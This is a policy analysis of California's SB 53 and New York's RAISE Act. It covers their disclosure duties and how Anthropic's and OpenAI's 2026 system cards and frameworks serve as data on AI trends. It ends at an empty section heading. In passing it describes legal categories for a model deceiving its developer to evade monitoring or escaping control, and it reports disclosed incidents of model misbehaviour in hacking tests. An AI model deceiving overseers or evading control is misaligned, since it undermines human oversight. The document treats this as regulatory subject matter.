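# Public transparency reports under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as data on AI trends

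## What are the two laws, and whom do they cover?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models to publish their safety procedures, publish a report with each new model, and send certain other information to state offices in confidence. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

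Anyone trying to estimate how fast AI is advancing has an interest in what these laws make public, though neither state wrote its law for forecasters. This is because a handful of companies hold most of the facts. These include how a model did on tests of dangerous skills before its release, what it could do with its safeguards off, and how far the company already relies on it for its own research. Outsiders can run their own tests once they have access to a model, but not while a company keeps it to itself.

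Identifying a trend requires both access to the facts and repeated measurements of the same quantity, made in the same way. Suppose a company reports in March that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and in September that the successor solved 70%. If the exercises, the number of attempts and the software around the model stayed the same, the difference is evidence about the models. If the company changed the exercises, or allowed ten attempts instead of one, the two figures are not directly comparable.

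In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature said that not all developers were reporting consistently and called for "standardized, and objective reporting" (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also wanted legislation to "track the frontier" of AI research. But the findings are not binding, and the sections that bind developers prescribe no common test or unit of measurement.

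### How the laws came about

SB 53 was California's second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including the means to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how riskily people used them. He then turned to a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report in June 2025 argued for public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology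 industry.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Hochul's stated complaint, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* put more weight on industry pressure, though both explanations can be true. The amending bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the December text, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 mostly describe a law that never took effect.

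Two of the dropped provisions would have mattered to forecasters. The December version required an annual independent third-party audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The audit would have given outsiders some check on developers' claims, though it covered safety procedures and would not have produced capability scores. The December version also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the cut-off for those models at $5 million of computing. The new text has no separate rule for distilled models.

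### Who counts as a frontier developer

Both laws now use nearly identical definitions. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model (trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication. The count includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that later turn a raw model into a product. A chip running at a million billion operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the AI chips that companies bought in bulk in 2023 and 2024, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips would take about 12 days at that speed, or about a month at the speeds that real training runs reach.

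A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to train one. A developer that starts a training run intended to pass the threshold is covered before the model is finished. A **large frontier developer** is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties that could produce data apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory that trains enormous models but sells almost nothing would owe the public only a short factual report with each release. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figures, the group of large developers can change every January, and a rise in the number of filings may mean only that another company has passed $500 million.

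Outsiders cannot easily tell who is covered, because neither law requires developers to publish the amount of computation used in training, and outside estimates are rough. SB 53 seems meant to address this difficulty. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify them. If the legislature moved the threshold on that advice, the set of reporting models would change, causing a series break (a change in definition or method after which new values cannot be compared with old ones). A fixed threshold would also cause a problem, though more slowly. As training methods improve, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations can match one that was well over the threshold a few years earlier, and nobody has to report it.

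The meaning of **deploy** determines when a duty arises. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. Releasing a model to a few chosen customers therefore looks like deployment, unlike previewing it for outside safety testers. Neither law defines **internal use**, which here means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Internal use triggers no public report on the model, however capable the model is.

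What large developers must assess is **catastrophic risk**: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lost share value does not count as damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
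- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item on the list doesn't seem to cover a hacker who directs a model closely at every step. The list also omits effects on jobs, elections and the pace of AI research itself, though a developer may discuss them. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form.

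The definition of a **critical safety incident** also sets a high bar. Three of its four cases require that harm has already happened: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Many alarming events could therefore occur in a year with no reports.

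### Where the information goes

The two main public documents are the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the transparency report, which it must publish before or together with a new or substantially modified model. A developer may include the report in its system card, an account of tests and safeguards that some companies were already publishing. Developers send their other required disclosures to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, in New York, to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

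| Recipient | What it receives | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| The public, on developers' websites | Frontier AI frameworks; transparency reports | Frameworks from large frontier developers; reports from all frontier developers, with risk-assessment summaries from large ones |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident reports; confidential summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Incident reports from all frontier developers and from members of the public; summaries from large ones |
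| New York's DIGIT (from January 2027) | The same two, plus disclosure statements on ownership and contacts | As in California; disclosure statements from large frontier developers |
| California's attorney general | Whistleblowers' reports | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York's attorney general | Incident reports and internal-use summaries that DIGIT decides to pass on | DIGIT |

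The attorneys general also enforce the laws by suing for civil penalties.

New York's law adds little to the information that California's already makes public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require identical, which is very nearly right. The lists of required subjects match item for item, though New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, a phrase California's law lacks. One document can presumably satisfy both states, so forecasters would have one public stream of documents rather than two. The new public item is DIGIT's list of the large developers that have registered, which should at least show which companies consider themselves covered. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating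 at least partly in that state, but that probably includes most commercial models of this size.

DIGIT can write rules, a power that California's statute does not give the state's own office. DIGIT may also consider new reporting or publication requirements.

### What is in force, and what starts in January

As of 4 December 2026, only SB 53 is in force, but New York is well into its preparations. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from local radio station WRFA, identified him as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the filing portal is already open, that large developers must register by 1 January, and that the attorney general announced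 a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Under current guidance, developers should submit internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The first full quarter under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so the first regular summaries should reach DIGIT by the end of April.

New York has also started a testing programme at Binghamton University, separate from the RAISE Act. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the programme's researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not fill the gap in information about unreleased models. That is correct for the public, but DIGIT will learn something about such models from the internal-use summaries.

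From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by the same date. DIGIT's annual reports start from 1 January 2028.

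### Could Washington override them?

A valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and for a year the Trump administration has been trying to use that principle against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and none by itself suspends SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

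Litigation is still a real threat. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a milder one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's account includes no similar suit or court order against California's or New York's law.

Congress could block state AI laws, which the executive branch has not managed to do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The current bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and as introduced it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party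 audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of both state laws.

Since the November elections, the bill has become more permissive toward state laws. Under the version Trahan summarized on 19 November, the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective than it is. She has not released the full text, so it is not yet clear whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. If so, forecasters might be better off if the federal law replaced the state ones. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and President Trump would still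 have to sign the bill. There was no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The state laws will probably operate undisturbed through at least the first months of 2027.

Federal incident reporting could also reduce the data available from the states. Both states allow their offices to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report. California's law has no such requirement, so the incident counts in its annual report could fall simply because developers had begun reporting to the federal government.

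## What must developers publish?

Both laws require only descriptions in the framework and the transparency report. Developers may include numbers in either document, but neither law requires them to publish a measurement of what their models can do.

California's requirements are in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, which came from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's are in sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law, which came from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The two texts nearly match on the framework and the report.

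### The framework

A large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it. Of the ten subjects the framework must cover, capability thresholds matter most to forecasters. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold might be the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The laws allow several tiers of threshold but set none, so each company chooses which abilities to measure, which tests to use, and where to set the thresholds.

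The developer must also describe the safeguards it applies based on those assessments, and how it reviews both the assessments and the safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines extensive use. The developer must separately describe how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It publishes this procedure but sends summaries of the actual assessments to state offices in confidence.

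The other subjects are mostly about how the company organises itself. It must describe how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards, protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and uses internal governance to make sure people follow these procedures. It must also explain how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practices, how it revisits and updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

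All ten duties require a developer to describe something, but the laws set few requirements for the practice itself. For example, neither law requires a developer to use outside evaluators, and a company could presumably write that it consults them when it sees fit. But a company must follow the framework it publishes. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

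This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" creates almost no obligation that a company could break, unlike a promise to give every model the same 200 biology questions and publish the scores. Forecasters would much prefer the more specific promise.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer's transparency report must contain seven basic items, which could fit on half a page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces (text, images, audio and so on), its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use.

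Even these simple fields leave room for interpretation. Neither law defines a release date. If a company gives a model to a few paying customers in March and to everyone in May, its report is due by March, but it could reasonably give either month as the release date. The laws also don't define what it means to support a language. One company might list the 12 languages in which it has tested its model, and another the 100 in which its model can hold a conversation. The modalities field covers only outputs, so a model that can process video but only write text counts as a text model. The restrictions to be reported are those that are "generally applicable", which seems to leave out exceptions that a company makes for particular customers.

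Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish anything more. The civil penalties in New York's RAISE Act for failing to publish apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its report would not be fined under that law.

A large frontier developer must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
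- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps that it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

These summaries are the only compulsory public items likely to contain information about a model's capabilities, but a company can leave out its test-by-test results. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and only assessments that the company made under its framework. The requirement doesn't cover scores on general tests of mathematics or programming, which forecasters rely on heavily, unless the framework uses them as evidence of danger. A company that involved no third parties can simply say so.

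Suppose a company wrote that it had assessed its model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, and that the model had reached none of its thresholds. That sentence would arguably satisfy the requirements on both assessments and results, because neither law fixes how much a summary must contain, though an attorney general might disagree. A forecaster could learn from it only that the model was below the company's own thresholds. Over many releases, such statements would show when the company first reported crossing a threshold, but not how close earlier models had come.

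### What kind of data the items yield

The table sorts all 21 items by the kind of data a developer must supply. The last column gives numbers that a developer could choose to include.

| Required item | Kind of data | Numbers it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework (large developers)** | | |
| Use of standards and best practices | Free text | – |
| Capability thresholds and their assessment | Free text | Cut-off scores |
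| Safeguards that follow from the assessments | Free text | Target failure rates |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Free text | – |
| Use of third parties | Free text | – |
| Updates, and the test for a substantial modification | Free text | Size of change that triggers a new report |
| Security of unreleased weights | Free text | – |
| Response to critical safety incidents | Free text | Response times |
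| Internal governance | Free text | – |
| Risk from internal use | Free text | Cut-off scores |
| **Transparency report (all frontier developers)** | | |
| Developer's website | Contact detail | – |
| Way to contact the developer | Contact detail | – |
| Release date | Date | – |
| Languages | Category (a list) | Count of languages |
| Output modalities | Category (a list) | Count of modalities |
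| Intended uses | Free text | – |
| General restrictions on use | Free text | – |
| **Transparency report (large developers only)** | | |
| Summary of risk assessments | Free text | Number of tests and attempts |
| Summary of results | Free text | Scores, error ranges |
| Summary of third-party involvement | Free text | Number of evaluators, days of access |
| Summary of other steps | Free text | – |

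Sixteen of the items are free text, two are lists of categories, two are contact details and one is a date. A reader might classify some items differently, for example by coding third-party involvement as yes or no, but no reasonable classification would make any of them a required measurement.

Several things that a forecaster would want are missing altogether. Neither text appears to require any of the following:

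- The amount of computing used in training. A published report therefore does not even establish that a model passed the legal threshold. Companies may publish system cards for smaller models too, and they don't have to label the ones that the law requires.
- Benchmark scores, meaning results on a fixed set of test questions or tasks.
- Test conditions, such as the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools available to the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which version of it the company tested.
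- Error ranges around any score.
- A common format. There is no template, and neither law creates a central archive of the documents, which sit on each company's own website.

Neither law clearly requires a company to publish error ranges or the number of exercises in a test, and without them readers may not be able to tell whether a higher score means a more capable model. Suppose a model solves 14 of 40 hacking exercises, or 35%. If those 40 are a sample of all the exercises the company might have used, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50% (a 95% confidence interval). A successor that solves 18 of the 40, or 45%, may be no better at hacking, but the company could call the result an improvement without giving the number of exercises.

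New York's text has the same gaps, even though Governor Hochul wrote in her December 2025 signing memorandum, reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, that she had agreed with the legislature to require frameworks "with standardized criteria". The findings in the State Senate's final text repeat California's call for standardised reporting, but the binding sections standardise only the list of subjects, and each company still writes its own criteria.

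### Rules that shape the data

A developer can publish its transparency report as part of a system card or another larger document, so required and voluntary content can appear together. A system card might give scores on dozens of tests, but the laws require the company to keep hardly any of them. Unless the company has committed to a test in its framework, it can drop the test from the next card, or change how it runs the test, without breaking either law. Forecasters can therefore track these scores over time only if the company chooses to keep reporting them on the same basis.

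The frequency of reports also depends on company policy, because neither law defines a "substantially modified" model. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has been substantially modified. If two companies each improved a model slightly every month, one could publish twelve reports in a year and the other only one. The number of reports would then reflect the companies' policies more than the pace of progress. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to reveal what test they apply.

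It is also unclear whether changes outside the model count as modifications. A company can give the same weights better software tools, or more time to work on each problem, and the resulting system may achieve much more. The company could still reasonably hold that the model has not changed. Neither law requires a developer to update an old report if someone discovers after release that a model can do more than earlier tests indicated. The reports are best read as a company's account of what it knew when it released the model.

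A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may not lead it to publish anything. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is probably the most useful publication rule for trend data, because it can show roughly when a series break occurred and the company's stated reason for the change.

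Because the laws allow 30 days to publish a change, a company could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model under it on 10 June, and publish the change on 1 July. For three weeks, readers of the model's transparency report might compare it with the old threshold. Reassessing older models under the new definition would let forecasters compare results from before and after the change, but the laws don't require this. They also don't require the company to keep the old version online, so anyone who wants to follow the changes may need to save copies.

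Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but neither law gives the public a right to see it afterwards.

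A redaction with a description is better than an unmarked omission, because the reader learns that something is missing and roughly what it is. But the redaction rule applies only to information that would otherwise have appeared in the document. A company that writes a brief summary without scores has nothing to redact, so a report without redactions may well contain less information than a report with several.

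Redactions may also remove the results forecasters need most. A company can safely publish that its model failed to help with a dangerous pathogen, but if the model succeeds, the company may have a good public-safety reason to withhold the details. Published results could then become sparser just as models approach the thresholds, and a forecaster who used only the remaining figures would underestimate progress.

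### What New York does differently

New York's law requires descriptions "in detail". It also requires the framework to cover how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California's requires it to cover how the developer "approaches" them. A statement of principles might satisfy California's wording, but New York's seems to call for an account of the company's actual procedures. New York may also have people to check this. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the new research centre at Binghamton will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Still, the law does not define "in detail", and a company can describe a procedure at length without giving any figures.

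New York's law also omits California's statement that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. The omission probably makes little difference, because a company could ignore the statement without penalty.

The larger addition is the disclosure statement, which the state codified as section 1428, N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give:

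- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- the names and details of three contacts.

The rules on owners are stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did so in the preceding five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who own 50% or more, and many public companies have no such owner. The law requires the owners' names but not the size of each stake. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

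DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list must leave out the contacts' details, but the law doesn't make clear whether it should include the developers' owners. The exclusion would be unnecessary if the list held only company names, so the drafters may have expected it to contain more.

Even a list of names alone would be useful, because a company that files as a large frontier developer is in effect telling the state that it meets both the computing and the revenue tests. Nothing else that either law makes public comes as close to an official statement about a company's use of computing. But readers could not tell from a new name which test the company had just met, and because renewals are two years apart, a company might stay on the list after it no longer qualified.

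The list will be complete only if companies register. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the group. The attorney general might also be able to use the larger penalties for failing to transmit a required document. Infobae reported that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how New York would act against companies that don't register.

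The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could apparently add a question about training compute to its form, though the answer would not automatically become public. DIGIT can also separately consider new publication requirements. The law's examples are information following a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. None of these measures capability, but the law does not limit DIGIT to them. If developers had to send in their frameworks, the state would at least have copies of successive versions in one place.

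## What have developers published since January 2026?

There is no central archive of frameworks and transparency reports, so counting them means checking each company's website. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to show how differently companies can approach the same requirements. The counts below cover only those two. Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, and their absence from the counts does not mean they failed to publish.

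### A new framework and an old policy

Anthropic wrote a new document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and published it on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the framework covers risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from AI systems that commit sabotage or escape control. It sets out tiers of capability for these risks and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The framework is available through an online portal that, at least in early January 2026, made the text hard to download or copy.

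Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. The company now has two public documents about catastrophic risk, and it has revised the voluntary one several times this year. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page records an update in February. By late May the policy had reached version 3.3, according to the AI commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He objected to its new description of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make such weapons, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which thezvi considers strictly harder to reach. He also noted that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy itself but as a clarification in the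 system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous risk report.

This arrangement may weaken the 30-day rule for publishing framework changes. Anthropic has named the Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so the rule presumably doesn't apply when the company changes only the RSP. Anthropic disclosed these RSP changes anyway, but a forecaster who followed only the legally required document could miss them. The system cards also don't distinguish the two documents. In the summaries of its May and June cards, Anthropic described its catastrophic risk tests as work under the RSP, while in September it named both documents.

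OpenAI's latest flagship report, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, judges the model against the company's Preparedness Framework. That policy is older than SB 53, and it sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each one calls for. The overview doesn't mention SB 53, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI treats the policy as its framework under California law.

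### The reports are system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept publishing system cards, which can also serve as transparency reports. Anthropic issued at least eight between February and late September 2026, starting with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A 232-page card for Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic then published a card for Claude Opus 4.8; a joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5; a joint card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1; and a card for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's main document from this period is its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also issued cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 earlier in the year.

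| Source | Model | Date (2026) | How the model compared with earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February | A "frontier model" with strong coding skills |
| All Things How | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, worse at one kind of retrieval from long texts |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Not beyond the company's most capable model |
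| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | June | Fable 5 was still the company's most capable generally available model in late July |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Best of the Sonnet line, behind the larger models |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | The company's most capable model |
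| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Level with or ahead of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed |

Three of Anthropic's eight cards describe models that the company rated no higher than one it already had. These cards may be evidence of cheaper or more convenient models, but they do not show that its best model had improved.

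The number of documents also differs from the number of models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so one card covers one trained model and two products. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card covering two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. A researcher who counted cards by publication date would record a single OpenAI release in September.

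The companies also revise their cards after publication. Anthropic's changelog for the Opus 4.6 card records edits on 6, 10 and 17 February. One changed a score on a test of image understanding from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another narrowed the stated scope of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the narrower wording matched its original promise. The first version of the card is also on Anthropic's servers, at a different address and without the list of corrections, so two researchers could cite the same card and report different figures.

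Some corrections affect what a result means. In June Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 card, which had described an unlimited token budget as a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A score achieved with an unlimited budget is weaker evidence of ability than the same score under a cap. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anthropic also rewrote the Fable 5 card's account of one group of safeguards after changing how they worked. The revised card describes the product more accurately, but anyone studying what the company knew on the release date also needs the original.

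### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5

On catastrophic risk, the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card mainly gives Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns help with making known weapons. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, which concerns new ones. Its stated reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

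The company finds that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's level at automating AI research, and still far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. Its internal measures show that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. That factor of two is a threshold rather than a measurement, and it is the only figure in the summary's paragraphs on catastrophic risk and hacking. Speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.9 times would both be consistent with the company's statement, but they would have very different implications for how soon AI might speed up its own development.

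The findings on hacking are also relative. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and that it sees no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Three weeks earlier, it had reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5. A reader could rank the models from these statements, but would need the scores in the body of the cards to estimate how much they differ.

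In July, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as very low for Fable 5. In the Fable 5.1 card, it changed the rating to "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents involving model behaviour in hacking tests, so the change may not reflect a measured difference between the two models.

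Anthropic refers readers of the Opus 5.5 card to its August *Risk Report* for the reasoning behind the rating. The public copy of that report is redacted, and one section covers the scope of redaction. So even if a company redacted nothing in a system card, part of the case for its conclusions could still be withheld from the public. The Risk Report also has notes on how it covers unreleased models.

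### Who tested it from outside

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the external evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on long and difficult tasks, published a more specific account of its work than the law appears to require. It worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model through Anthropic's API for 10 business days. Its five tasks included a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and a test of conceptual argument.

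METR tried to determine whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and the summary does not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

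In the card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR's description supports that sentence for AI research, but the testing was not an outside check on the whole risk assessment. A forecaster who records third-party involvement only as yes or no would lose the most useful details, which are the length of access, the number of tasks and the questions the evaluator asked.

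### Where the required items are

Anthropic's format is easiest to see in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, which has at least 210 pages. The table lists the law's items for transparency reports, with some combined, and shows where the card addresses them. The last row is a matter of judgement because the law doesn't define what counts as another step under the framework.

| Required item | Pages | What Anthropic gives |
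|---|---|---|
| Website | Cover | Its address |
| Way to make contact | 12 | A link to the support page |
| Release date | Cover | 1 September 2026 |
| Languages | 11 | "Multilingual", with quality that varies by language |
| Output modalities | 11 | Text only |
| Intended uses and restrictions | 11–12 | General use for Fable 5.1, vetted users for Mythos 5.1, and a link to the usage policy |
| Risk assessments and their results | 14–58 | Weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and hacking |
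| Third-party involvement | 13, 40–42, 57–58 | A general statement, then accounts of particular tests |
| Other steps under the framework | 14, 45 | The process for risk reports, and safeguards against misuse in hacking |

Anthropic answered the simple items in a few lines. The required entry on languages gives forecasters little information, because they can't tell from the word "multilingual" how many languages the model supports. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports results on two sets of multilingual test questions. The law doesn't ask for these results, but they are more informative about the model.

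The sections on the company's main risk thresholds and on hacking take up 45 pages, about a fifth of the card. Another 49 pages assess the model's alignment, which arguably bears on the legal category of a model escaping control. General capabilities, including programming, mathematics, office work and biology, take up 40 pages, and the model's welfare takes up 27. All of the welfare material is voluntary, and so is most of the capabilities section, which most resembles an ordinary record of AI progress.

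In this card, Anthropic also names the Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It says it ran most of the evaluations itself, though it also uses outside evaluators under that framework. It tested versions of the model with and without safeguards, so readers have to check which version each result is for. A score for Mythos 5.1 is closer to what the underlying model can do, while a score for Fable 5.1 reflects what an ordinary customer gets.

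### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

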